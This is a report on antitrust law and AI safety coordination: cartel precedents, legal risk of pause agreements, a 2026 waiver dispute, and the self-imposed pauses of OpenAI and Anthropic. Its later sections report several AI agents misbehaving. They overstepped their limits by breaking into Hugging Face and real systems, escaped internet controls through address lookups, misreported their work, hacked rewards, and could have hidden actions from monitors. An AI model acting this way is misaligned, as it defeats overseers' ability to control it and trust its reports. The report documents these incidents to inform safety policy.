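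In January 1969 the US Justice Department sued the association, General Motors, Ford, Chrysler and American Motors, alleging that since 1953 they had agreed not to compete in developing and fitting pollution controls. According to the government, they agreed in 1964 to tell California that they couldn't fit exhaust devices before the 1967 model year. That June the state approved four devices from independent manufacturers, which meant state law would require one on 1966 cars. By August the car makers had announced that their own devices would be ready for the 1966 models.

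The companies denied wrongdoing and settled in October 1969, so no court tested the evidence. The consent decree barred them from agreeing to delay pollution controls and from exchanging confidential information about those controls. It also restricted joint statements to regulators about emissions standards.

The European Commission brought a similar case half a century later. In July 2021 it fined the Volkswagen group about €502 million and BMW about €373 million. Daimler avoided a fine of about €727 million because it had revealed the cartel. Between 2009 and 2014, the companies' engineers had met to discuss diesel cars that inject AdBlue, a urea solution, into the exhaust to break down nitrogen oxides. Using more AdBlue can clean the exhaust better but requires a larger tank or more frequent refills. The companies agreed on tank sizes and the distance a car should travel between refills,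 and shared estimates of how much AdBlue their cars would use. The Commission found that this let each company be confident that its rivals would not clean exhausts better than the law required, although they had the technology to do so.

The Commission had never treated a limit on technical development alone as a cartel, so it reduced the fines. It also told the companies which parts of their cooperation were acceptable, including a standard filler neck for the AdBlue tank and common quality standards for the liquid. They were not allowed to agree on how well each company's system would clean the exhaust.

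SAFA's founders could face a similar temptation. If a stronger filter against biological weapons also made a model refuse more legitimate questions from scientists, a developer that added it alone might lose customers. All the developers would therefore save money by agreeing that nobody needs to go beyond the current standard, which would turn a minimum into a maximum. The Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors address this risk in sustainability standards by requiring that participants remain free to exceed the agreed level. A safety body could easily adopt the same rule.

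The California episode also suggests a risk in joint statements. If the three founders jointly told the US government that a month of testing before release was impractical, officials would have few independent experts to ask. A competitor that answered separately might say it could do the testing in that time.

### How US courts judge an agreement

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". Almost any contract restrains somebody's trade, so the courts ask whether the restraint is unreasonable. They treat a few kinds of agreement as illegal per se, including agreements to fix prices, divide up customers, or limit output without any wider joint project. In these cases the plaintiff only has to prove that the agreement existed, and the judge will not consider whether the prices were fair or the motive was good.

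Courts judge most other agreements by the rule of reason. The plaintiff must first show that the agreement harms competition in a particular market. The companies can reply that it also helps competition, for example by making a better product possible. The plaintiff can still win by showing that the companies could have achieved the same benefit with a less restrictive agreement. Defendants win most of these cases, so the outcome depends heavily on which standard the court applies.

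The Justice Department, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), state attorneys general and private plaintiffs can all sue, and private plaintiffs can claim three times their losses. Federal officials who favor an agreement therefore can't protect a company from a class action or a state lawsuit.

Safety is a weaker defence to an antitrust claim than it may seem. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, cites the Supreme Court's decision in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society had banned competitive bidding in its code of ethics and argued that price competition would lead to dangerous engineering. The Court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Congress had decided that competition was good for the public, and a profession could not ask judges to exempt it from that policy.

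An AI developer that defended an agreement by claiming that competition makes everyone careless would be repeating nearly the same argument as the engineers. It would do better to argue that a common test helps customers compare models or gives them the confidence to buy. The engineers' case allows for this argument, because the Court accepted that professional rules may sometimes promote competition.

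Felstead, a fellow at the Center for Law & AI Risk, suggests that a court might treat frontier AI more charitably because the worst harms would fall on people who never bought the product. This is reasonable as policy but awkward under the rule of reason, where courts weigh harm and benefit to competition. Protecting strangers from a biological attack is valuable, but it doesn't make the market for AI models work better. The founders would have a stronger argument if they cited benefits to their own customers, although the case for a strict safety constraint rests largely on harm to everyone else.

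### A shared test, a release threshold and a pause

SAFA's three founders might agree only to use the same tests. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, considers joint testing and sharing incident reports unlikely to raise serious antitrust concerns. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models in 2025. According to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026), they were later negotiating a legally binding agreement to continue, under which each would get access to the other's commercial models to look for weaknesses and would promise not to keep the other's data.

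Testing a rival's model before release is riskier, because the tester learns what the rival is about to sell and can often guess when. Felstead warns that exchanging release dates or pricing plans can help companies coordinate without an explicit agreement. An independent laboratory could reduce the risk by running the tests itself and telling other developers only about dangers their own models might share. That would also be better for safety, since rivals stand to gain from one another's failures.

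A common release threshold is harder to classify. If the founders promise not to release any model that fails the test until an outsider confirms the fix, they have agreed to limit what they sell. But the promise covers only a defined defect, and each company decides for itself how quickly to develop and repair its models. Many industry product standards work roughly like this. A court could therefore apply the rule of reason, especially if the test is objective and the founders don't control the tester. A plaintiff would reply that safety is a pretext for the companies' agreement to delay one another's products.

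The founders could lower the antitrust risk by having SAFA deny failed models a certificate but still let developers sell them. The rule would then constrain developers only if enough customers refused to buy uncertified models. Antitrust law gives lawyers a respectable reason to recommend this weaker rule, and outsiders may not be able to tell whether a founder that follows the advice is worried about antitrust law or glad to avoid a stricter rule.

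An agreed pause carries the greatest legal risk. Felstead applies the law to a plan by researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. Under the plan, when a frontier model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer stops work on it, and other developers stop work on similar models until they have found adequate safeguards. Alaga and Schuett describe four versions, and Felstead finds that the legal risk depends on how the developers commit to pausing. If each developer decides alone, there is no agreement and little basis for a lawsuit. If they sign a contract together, a court could rule it illegal per se as a limit on output.

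In another version, each developer signs a separate contract with the same independent auditor, and the auditor tells all of them to pause if one model fails a test. Felstead thinks this is easier to defend, but he notes that one company's failed test would still stop its rivals' work, so a court might treat the separate contracts as a single agreement. In the fourth version, a law requires the pause, and companies that obey a law are not conspiring.

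| Arrangement | What the developers promise | Antitrust risk in the US |
|---|---|---|
| Shared test | To use the same test and report safety results | Low, if they exchange no commercial plans |
| Certificate | To let SAFA withhold its mark from a failed model, which they may still sell | Low to moderate, depending on who can obtain the mark |
| Common release threshold | To hold back a failed model until an outsider confirms the fix | Uncertain; the rule of reason is arguable |
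| Separate decisions to pause | Nothing | Low |
| Pause through a shared auditor | To stop when the auditor reports a failure, including a rival's | Considerable, but with a defence |
| Direct agreement to pause | To one another, to stop under agreed conditions | High; possibly illegal per se |
| Pause required by law | Nothing beyond obeying the law | None for obeying it |

Felstead points out that a pause works only if developers commit to it, notify one another, verify compliance and punish breaches, but that each of these steps helps a plaintiff prove an agreement exists. In the two-developer game, restraint required a large enough penalty and a high enough chance of detection, and a contract that provides both would be excellent evidence in court.

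Even an agreement to follow stricter rules can attract an antitrust investigation. In July 2019, Ford, Honda, BMW and Volkswagen accepted tighter emissions limits from California than the federal government was planning. The Justice Department soon opened an antitrust inquiry, and critics accused the Trump administration of punishing companies that had sided with California. The department closed the inquiry without action in February 2020, but a cautious company lawyer would still consider the risk of being investigated over a similar agreement.

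### Whom the statutes protect

Congress has eased the rules for joint research since 1984. The current law, the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, requires courts to judge a qualifying joint venture by the rule of reason. If the companies notify the government of their venture, a successful plaintiff can recover only its actual losses, rather than three times that amount. Felstead thinks joint work on test methods, or on measuring how well a model resists attack, would probably qualify.

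The Act excludes agreements that restrict how a participant markets or provides its products, with some exceptions. It also excludes agreements to divide markets and exchanges of commercial information that the project doesn't need. It can therefore protect developers while they design a test together, but probably not when they agree to hold back a model that fails. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* also describes the Act's protection for agreements to slow development as only partial. Felstead's *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (2026) proposes that Congress amend the Act to allow a pause after a specific danger appears, if the process is transparent, temporary and open to review.

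The Standards Development Organization Advancement Act of 2004 extended similar protection to standards bodies. To qualify, a body must meet conditions such as openness and balance, which are much the same as those federal agencies look for when they adopt private standards. Courts then judge its work on standards, including the use of standards in testing and certification, under the rule of reason. The body can also limit the damages it might owe by notifying the government.

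The companies that take part do not get this protection, because the Act's definition of a standards development organisation excludes participants. It covers a body such as the American Society of Mechanical Engineers, the publisher held liable in *Hydrolevel*, but not the manufacturers on its committees. If SAFA qualified and gave notice, and customers later proved that an unlawful release rule had cost them $100 million, SAFA's liability would be limited to $100 million, but the founders could owe $300 million. SAFA itself might not qualify, because a body controlled by three developers would struggle to show openness and balance.

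FINRA has some protection from antitrust law that SAFA would lack. In *Gordon v. New York Stock Exchange* (1975), the Supreme Court held that antitrust law did not apply to the exchange's fixed commission rates, because Congress had put them under the SEC's supervision. Courts don't extend this immunity to everything a regulated industry does, but the founders lost their best argument for it, and the power to enforce a rule, when they dropped federal oversight from the plan.

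Two existing procedures could partly reassure developers. A company can ask the Justice Department for a business review of a proposed agreement. The department may reply that it has no present intention to sue, that it would sue, or that it declines to say. Even a favourable reply doesn't prevent the department or private plaintiffs from suing later. Felstead suggests that developers may avoid the procedure because an inconclusive reply could leave them worse off. He also mentions section 708 of the Defense Production Act, which lets the president sponsor voluntary agreements among companies for national defence and gives participants a defence against antitrust claims. A pause supervised in this way would need the president's support.

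### The dispute over a waiver in 2026

Dario Amodei of Anthropic brought these questions to wider attention on 12 September 2026, in an essay calling on the industry to slow the improvement of its models. He wrote that the US government would "need to issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* in The Indian Express. "Safety conversations" suggests an exchange of information, but companies would need much more legal protection for the slowdown the essay called for.

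OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said on 15 September that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks and saw no need for the waiver. He compared the work to safety cooperation among airlines, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety*. Airlines share information about faults and near misses, but they don't agree to ground one another's planes. Lehane's comparison therefore supports a shared test or incident reporting system better than it supports a pause.

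Amodei and OpenAI may disagree less than they appear to. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety* reports that the talks appear to be about cooperating on safety rather than a broader agreement to slow or stop development. If so, OpenAI could be right that its talks need no waiver, and Amodei could be right that a coordinated slowdown would need one. Miller's *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* argues that developers have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests.

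FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson responded the day Lehane spoke, saying that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for new regulation and an antitrust exemption at once, because the regulation could protect them from new competitors. He presented this as his personal opinion and did not name Anthropic. Ferguson does not oppose all cooperation between rivals. In December 2024, as a commissioner, he voted against withdrawing the government's guidelines on it.

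The request for an exemption drew criticism from both parties. Lina Khan, Ferguson's predecessor, and Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Justice Department's Antitrust Division under President Biden, also thought existing law was adequate. According to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*, Kanter believes legitimate work on safety and security needs no exemption because the law doesn't prohibit it. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request "a ruse".

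The Justice Department was more accommodating. Stanley Woodward, who oversees its Antitrust Division, said on 17 September that the administration was considering whether to update a 2014 policy statement on cybersecurity. That statement assured companies that they could generally share technical information about attacks, such as a hacker's methods and defences against them. Woodward offered a meeting to any frontier developer with a concern but said none had asked for one, according to Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*.

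That matters because a company really held back by antitrust law would be expected to ask what the law allows. There may be innocent explanations, since Amodei had published his essay only five days earlier and a meeting can draw unwelcome attention. By 7 October, AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Such an exemption would go well beyond the narrow waiver Amodei had described.

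Updated guidance would help with some kinds of cooperation more than others. The 2014 statement covers threats and defences, which have close equivalents in AI, such as jailbreaks and stolen models, but it does not settle whether rivals may agree on release dates or the pace of development. The Justice Department and the FTC were also rewriting their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors, last issued in 2000, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). In the old guidelines, the agencies promised not to challenge most collaborations whose members held no more than 20% of the market, but SAFA's founders probably couldn't have relied on that promise.

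Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, proposed a narrow antitrust exemption for sharing information about loss of control over AI, cyber and biological threats, and attempts by Chinese companies to take data. Asianet Newsable, citing an unnamed source, reports that they had added it to the annual defence bill. As described, the exemption would protect sharing this information but not a promise to hold back a model. Amodei moved on to proposals for legislation in November. That month, contributors to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) were still debating whether a coordinated slowdown needs special protection.

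On 18 September, four consumers filed a class action, *Buist v. Anthropic*, against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI in a federal court in California. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs accuse the companies of agreeing to slow the improvement of competing products. The plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as an offer and his rivals' replies as acceptance. They cite Altman's statement that OpenAI would not wait for an exemption as evidence that the companies knew the legal risk. They cite no leaked emails or secret meetings, and they don't allege that the safety concerns are fake.

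The plaintiffs face obstacles. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court held that showing that rivals acted alike is not enough, and a chief executive who says he agrees with an essay has not obviously promised anything. The consumers must also show that a slowdown harmed them. And companies may generally lobby the government together, even for a law that would reduce competition, so asking for a waiver is not itself a violation. This freedom does not necessarily extend to lobbying a private standards body. Allied Tube lost that argument after it packed the vote on plastic tubing. Still, six days of public statements were enough to prompt a lawsuit, and a written agreement with dates and penalties would give plaintiffs much more evidence.

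### Could safety rules keep competitors out?

Aidan Gomez, the Cohere co-founder who called the leading laboratories a cartel, objects mainly to who would write the rules. He argued that the job should not go to "a small group of commercially aligned companies behind an antitrust waiver". David Sacks made a similar charge in October 2025, before SAFA existed. As the White House's AI adviser, he accused Anthropic of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for state laws that he thought were hurting start-ups. Sacks later preferred Hassabis's plan over direct government regulation, so he did not object to every industry body.

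"Cartel" can describe a group that limits its own members' sales or one that restricts outside competitors. An ordinary cartel does the first, which helps competitors because they can pick up the customers. If SAFA only delayed its founders' models, Cohere should benefit. Gomez has more reason to worry if the rules also apply to Cohere, or if customers stop buying from companies without SAFA's approval.

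The economists Steven Salop and David Scheffman explained in *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983) that a dominant company can gain from a rule that raises its own costs if the rule raises its competitors' costs more. Suppose a rule adds $1 per unit to the dominant company's costs and $3 per unit to its rivals' costs. The rivals produce less, and the dominant company can now charge $2 more and still sell as many units as before, so it earns an extra $1 on each. In general, the company gains if the price it can charge for its original output rises by more than its average cost.

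For a dominant company, raising rivals' costs has advantages over selling at a loss to drive them out. The company need not lose money for years in the hope of raising prices later, and it can profit even if its rivals survive. It can also present the measure as a standard that applies equally to everyone. Salop and Scheffman included product standards among the possible methods.

Suppose SAFA's rules cost each developer $50 million a year for staff, computing time, audits and record-keeping. A developer with $65 billion in yearly revenue would spend less than 0.1% of it on compliance. One with $250 million in revenue would spend 20%, which could easily wipe out its profit or use up the money for its next model.

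| | Large developer | Small developer |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly revenue | $65 billion | $250 million |
| Compliance cost | $50 million | $50 million |
| Cost as a share of revenue | 0.08% | 20% |

The large developer could even profit from the rule. If it keeps half of each extra dollar of sales as profit, it needs another $100 million in sales to recover its $50 million. That is 40% of the small developer's sales but only about 0.15% of its own. A fixed yearly cost doesn't make each additional sale more expensive, so it helps the large developer mainly by causing a rival to shrink or a newcomer to give up.

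A delay, by contrast, costs a large developer more money than a small one. Suppose a release rule holds back each developer's new model for a few weeks and costs it 1% of yearly revenue. The large developer loses $650 million and the small one $2.5 million. A founder that mainly wanted to exclude competitors would therefore prefer expensive paperwork to a test that could delay its own launch. Outsiders can use this to judge SAFA's motives roughly. If its rules require heavy documentation but delay few models, that would support Gomez's suspicion. A rule that regularly delayed the founders' models would be a poor way to exclude Cohere.

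Data on privacy regulation suggest that the risk of shutting out competitors is real, though not necessarily lasting. The economists Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg studied websites before and after the EU's data protection law took effect in 2018. Shortly after it did, the sites used about 15% fewer outside technology vendors, and the vendors' market became about 17% more concentrated. But the number of vendors the sites used had recovered by the end of the year. Large vendors had no vote on the law, so the increase in concentration doesn't show that anyone intended to exclude competitors.

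A North Carolina case comes closer to what Gomez fears. Six of the eight members of the state's dental board were practising dentists. After people without a dental licence began to offer cheap teeth whitening, the board sent dozens of letters ordering them to stop. The dentists who complained to the board mostly objected to the low prices rather than any injury to patients. The board argued that it was exempt from antitrust law as a state agency, but the Supreme Court disagreed in 2015 because the dentists who controlled the board had acted without active state supervision. SAFA would have even less public authority than that board.

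The critics have commercial interests too. Cohere sells AI models and would prefer lower compliance costs whether or not a safeguard is necessary. Ferguson said in August that competition among developers was "pretty ferocious" and that the cost of building a competitive model seemed to be falling, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (2026). Both make it harder for a few companies to control the market. But if building a model becomes cheaper, a fixed $50 million for compliance becomes a larger share of a newcomer's costs.

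### Does an exemption for smaller models answer the charge?

Hassabis's July proposal exempted any model below the frontier threshold, which rebuts the claim that safety rules would shut out the whole start-up sector. A start-up that adapts an existing small model for hospitals, or a university that trains a modest one, would pay nothing. In the example, the small developer's compliance cost would fall from 20% of revenue to zero.

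The exemption helps much less when a company wants to compete at the frontier. Suppose the small developer builds a model that crosses the threshold and would earn it an extra $40 million a year. If crossing adds $50 million in compliance costs, the company loses $10 million by releasing the model. A founder already pays those costs for its existing models, so its next release may add little to them. The exemption therefore protects companies that stay behind the leaders, but the strongest form of the exclusion charge is about companies that try to catch up.

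An exemption based on revenue would protect challengers better. In his 2025 reply to Sacks, Amodei pointed out that Anthropic had supported a California safety law whose main requirements exempt developers with less than $500 million in yearly revenue. The small developer in the example would escape those requirements even with a frontier model. But a model that can help someone attack a power grid is just as dangerous when its owner has few customers. Hassabis's threshold covers that model, though it places a heavier burden on a small competitor.

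SAFA could keep the capability threshold but change how testing is funded. If it ran the tests itself and charged each developer 0.1% of revenue, the large developer would pay $65 million and the small one $250,000. The small company would still need staff to deal with the testers, and a failed test would still delay its model, but the fee would no longer determine whether it could afford to compete. FINRA already bases part of its fees on each firm's revenue.

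An exemption can also hurt the companies it is meant to help. If banks and governments require SAFA's approval, a company below the threshold may lose a contract for lack of a certificate, even though it is exempt. Exempt companies should be able to request the same test at a reasonable price. In *Radiant Burners v. Peoples Gas* (1961), a manufacturer claimed that a gas industry association had unfairly refused to approve its burner and that utilities in the association would not supply gas for it. The Supreme Court allowed the antitrust claim to proceed. A similar case against SAFA would be strongest if its founders, which sell cloud services or have partners that do, refused to carry uncertified models.

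The effect on competitors would also depend on who sets the threshold. If SAFA raised its benchmarks too slowly, the rules would gradually cover smaller companies whose models were no longer unusual. If it chose benchmarks that a close competitor did well on, that competitor would face the full cost of compliance sooner. The founders had not said whether a board with an independent majority, as in Hassabis's proposal, would make these decisions.

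## Do frontier developers limit their own products without a common rule?

OpenAI and Anthropic held back work on their own models in 2026, although no shared body required it. Most of the pauses lasted days or weeks, and each company decided for itself when to stop and restart. The written safety policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind allowed them to relax safeguards if a rival had weaker ones.

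### What OpenAI and Anthropic held back

After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. According to its 18 August statement, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and is trained to do more of whatever scored well. OpenAI kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company was still holding back some smaller experimental runs on 1 September.

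OpenAI delayed its next flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, for a different reason. On 7 August it announced that Astra might have reached the "critical" level for cyberattacks in its own safety policy, the Preparedness Framework. A model at this level can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. The framework required OpenAI to slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggests that no frontier developer had made such a commitment over cyber risks before.

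By 1 September, OpenAI had concluded that Astra was at the critical level and that new safeguards made it safe enough to release. OpenAI began the launch two days later with a limited set of organisations, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). That was 27 days after the delay was announced, but outsiders can't tell how much time OpenAI lost, because it had never published a launch date.

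After the launch, OpenAI continued to limit Astra's most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers, and planned to extend them later to more people who defend computer systems. In OpenAI's own tests of attempts to get around the safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also warned customers that the safety checks would sometimes interrupt legitimate work. Of all the measures of 2026, these restrictions come closest to a lasting safety constraint on a product already on sale, although OpenAI alone decides when to lift them.

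On 20 September, another agent got around OpenAI's controls. Its training task was to identify a blogger from a few clues, using a stored copy of the web. When its searches failed, the agent found it could still query the system that looks up internet addresses, and it used those queries to pass questions to a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run and then paused "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models (quoted in Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*). It also abandoned the model involved. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October (The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*).

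During that pause, on 28 September, OpenAI said it would not launch GPT-6.1 Astra, an update planned for October. In tests, the model had exceeded its authorised tasks and sometimes misreported what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

Anthropic's pauses were narrower. On 30 July it disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests. It then stopped outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models, briefly stopped its own, and paused training in the riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. An environment is the set of tasks, tools and scoring rules in which a model trains. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that most of this training had resumed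 by 31 August, but some high-risk environments were still waiting for review.

The same post describes two earlier measures. In February, Anthropic discarded three days of training on its Mythos Preview model after noticing the model was finding ways to earn rewards without doing the task. In April, it froze all changes to its main training environments for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of the environments.

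In November, Anthropic postponed pre-training of its next frontier model until January. Pre-training is the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge collection of text and other data. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the delay is at least six weeks and that Anthropic is also moving more than 100 additional employees to safety work.

| Measure | When | Duration | Had an incident just occurred? |
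|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic freezes changes to training environments | April | About a month | No public one |
| OpenAI pauses reinforcement learning | July–August | Two weeks; longer for the largest run | Yes, the attack on Hugging Face |
| Anthropic pauses riskier training environments | August | Several weeks | Yes, Claude's unauthorised access to outside systems |
| OpenAI delays GPT-6 Astra | From 7 August to 3 September | Unknown, without an original launch date | Yes, but Astra was not involved |
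| OpenAI pauses training and tool use | From 20 September to 1 October | 11 days | Yes, an agent's escape from internet controls |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | 28 September | No new date given | Yes, but the stated reason was the model's test results |
| Anthropic delays pre-training | November to January | At least six weeks | No, according to Anthropic |

### What the restraint cost

Neither company has said how much its pauses cost. OpenAI wrote that securing its research environments had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research". Unlike the pauses, its new monitoring is a continuing expense. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring takes about 20% as much computing power as the model activity it covers.

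Amodei called six weeks a substantial delay, because the leading US developers are often only a few months apart. If Anthropic had a three-month lead, a six-week delay would use up nearly half of it. But starting pre-training later delays the finished model by the same amount only if nothing else would have held it up. Anthropic can also use the computers for other research or to serve customers during the delay.

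The effect on sales was probably smaller than the list of pauses suggests, because both companies kept selling their existing models. When OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, it lost only the income the improved version would have added, since it was still selling GPT-6 Astra, released less than four weeks earlier. The timing was still inconvenient, because OpenAI had planned to put the new version into ChatGPT and its coding product Codex, and its developer conference was about to begin.

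Some of the work also benefited Anthropic commercially. In the spring, the company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams temporarily stopped developing most new features. This made the company harder to steal from. The November programme includes restricted computing clusters that protect Anthropic's model weights, which are the numbers that make up a trained model and probably the company's most valuable property.

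### Safety policies that depend on rivals

In its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, Anthropic promised to pause training if a model's abilities outran its safeguards. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed that unconditional promise. Anthropic now no longer expects to pause a dangerous model if the company lacks a "significant lead" over its competitors. The policy therefore calls for restraint when Anthropic is far ahead and waiting would hurt it least, but the company may continue in a close race, when the pressure to cut corners is strongest.

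The old promise was weaker than many people believed. Anthropic had always been free to revise the policy. Under the version in force in 2025, if a rival passed a danger threshold without equivalent protection, Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards". It would then have had to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate. Version 3.0 added regular risk reports and a move towards outside review, which may give the public more information than the old policy did, but it removed the written duty to stop that outsiders could point to.

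OpenAI's clause, in the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, is more detailed. It applies if a rival releases a model with dangerous capabilities but without comparable safeguards. OpenAI may then lower its own requirements if it has rigorously confirmed the facts and judges that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must announce the change and keep its safeguards "at a level more protective than the other AI developer".

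Suppose OpenAI requires a filter that blocks 95% of dangerous questions about biology, and a rival releases an equally capable model that blocks 50%. OpenAI could then lower its requirement to 60%. The argument is that attackers would use the rival's model anyway, so the stricter filter would protect hardly anyone. That is reasonable if the two models are equally capable and equally easy to obtain. But OpenAI makes that judgement itself, and if every other developer had a clause allowing this, they could all lower their requirements to just above those of the least careful company.

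Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is vaguer. Its February 2025 version says that some safeguards do little for society unless all relevant developers adopt them, so Google's adoption of the framework's protocols "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protections". The clause doesn't specify how many companies must fall short, what evidence Google needs or how far Google may relax its safeguards, so it would be almost impossible to show that Google had misused the clause.

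A company in the assurance game, which prefers restraint as long as its rivals hold back too, would want such a clause, but so would a company looking for an excuse. The clauses also don't reliably predict what a developer does next. Anthropic removed its promise to pause in February, froze its training environments in April and postponed its next model in November. OpenAI slowed Astra as its framework required, but less than two weeks later it announced that it would revise the framework. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) describes this as a rewrite of a document that dates mostly from 2023, when many of the dangers were still theoretical. OpenAI will decide whether the revised framework is stricter or looser.

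### How well companies kept earlier promises

Sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made eight voluntary safety commitments to the White House in 2023 and 2024. In a 2025 study, Jennifer Wang and her co-authors broke these commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for public evidence that each company had met them. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple, which had signed a year after the first group, scored lowest, at 13%. The average score was just over half overall, but 17% for protecting model weights against theft, where 11 companies scored zero.

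These scores measure what companies disclosed, which can differ from what they did. A company may protect its weights well and say nothing, since a detailed description would help a thief. The study shows only that outsiders couldn't check security at 11 companies, not that it was poor. The commitments were also fairly undemanding. They covered matters such as testing, reporting and research, and none required a company to hold back a model that failed a test, so a high score is evidence of good disclosure rather than restraint.

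The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigned for a six-month pause in AI training in 2023, grades developers in its AI Safety Index. For the December 2025 edition, it collected public documents and companies' questionnaire answers on 35 indicators in six areas, and eight outside experts then gave letter grades. Anthropic and OpenAI each got a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. None of the eight companies got higher than a D for plans to control AI systems that might exceed human abilities.

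The grades depend on the experts' judgement and on how much a company chooses to publish. A C+ doesn't correspond to a fixed measure, such as a given chance of an accident, and a panel less worried about advanced AI might have marked more generously. The institute also has a position in the debate, although it left the grading to outsiders. The December edition came out before the pauses of 2026, so it can't show whether they would have improved the grades.

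OpenAI's new monitoring procedure is a more direct test of whether a company keeps its own rules. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), the safety, security and research teams must pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is a false alarm. On 20 September, five weeks after OpenAI announced the procedure, a run did not stop automatically after an alert, and staff were unsure whether to stop it. They stopped it about two and a half hours after a reviewer had acknowledged the alert. OpenAI reported the lapse itself, which counts in its favour, but the lapse shows that a company can fail to follow a rule it adopted sincerely.

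Outside checks have been uneven. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit, found a flaw in OpenAI's internal systems that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI told the two non-profits it had fixed all the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes. In September, Anthropic decided not to submit Claude Mythos 5.1 to the UK government's AI Security Institute before release, which Fladgate calls a first for a major model. Both companies have since promised to admit embedded evaluators, who could see more.

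### Concern, embarrassment or commercial pressure?

A company may hold back a model because it fears the harm, because an incident has embarrassed it, or because customers, investors, employees, courts or officials are pressuring it. In each case it would probably say publicly that it was putting safety first.

Some of the measures came too early to have been motivated by public embarrassment. Anthropic discarded the Mythos training in February and froze its environments in April, months before the summer's incidents became public. OpenAI had also paused internal access to a model built for long tasks after the model failed in ways that earlier tests had missed. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) described that pause on 20 July, a day before the company revealed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. Concern about harm fits these cases well, but so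 does ordinary quality control, because a model that cheats in training may also cheat on a customer's work.

The incident clearly contributed to OpenAI's first training pause. Axios reports that Sam Altman said the breach forced OpenAI to pause. But an incident can change a company's estimate of the danger as well as damage its reputation, and dated internal records could help show how much each contributed to the pause. If OpenAI stopped its models before it expected the public to learn of the attack, publicity is a weaker explanation, although OpenAI may still have feared claims from the companies its agents had broken into.

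Anthropic's August pauses followed incidents too, but its public position was mixed. On 14 August it said that it would not need to pause work on its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its risk report. Two and a half weeks later it disclosed that it had paused some training environments for several weeks. The two statements are compatible because a company can pause part of a model's training and continue the rest. A company that only wanted to look cautious would probably have announced the pause sooner. Anthropic told Axios that it needed the time to install real-time monitoring and strengthen its isolated test environments (*Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, 2026).

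The delay to Astra is better evidence of concern. Astra had no part in the Hugging Face attack, and OpenAI delayed it because of its own tests. In one test, the model built an attack that took control of a computer when its browser opened a file. The harm would have been mostly to people who were not OpenAI's customers. But the US government had already made OpenAI change an earlier model before release, and OpenAI voluntarily told the White House about the Astra delay. Fear of another intervention, or of lawsuits if criminals had used the model, may have contributed to the decision.

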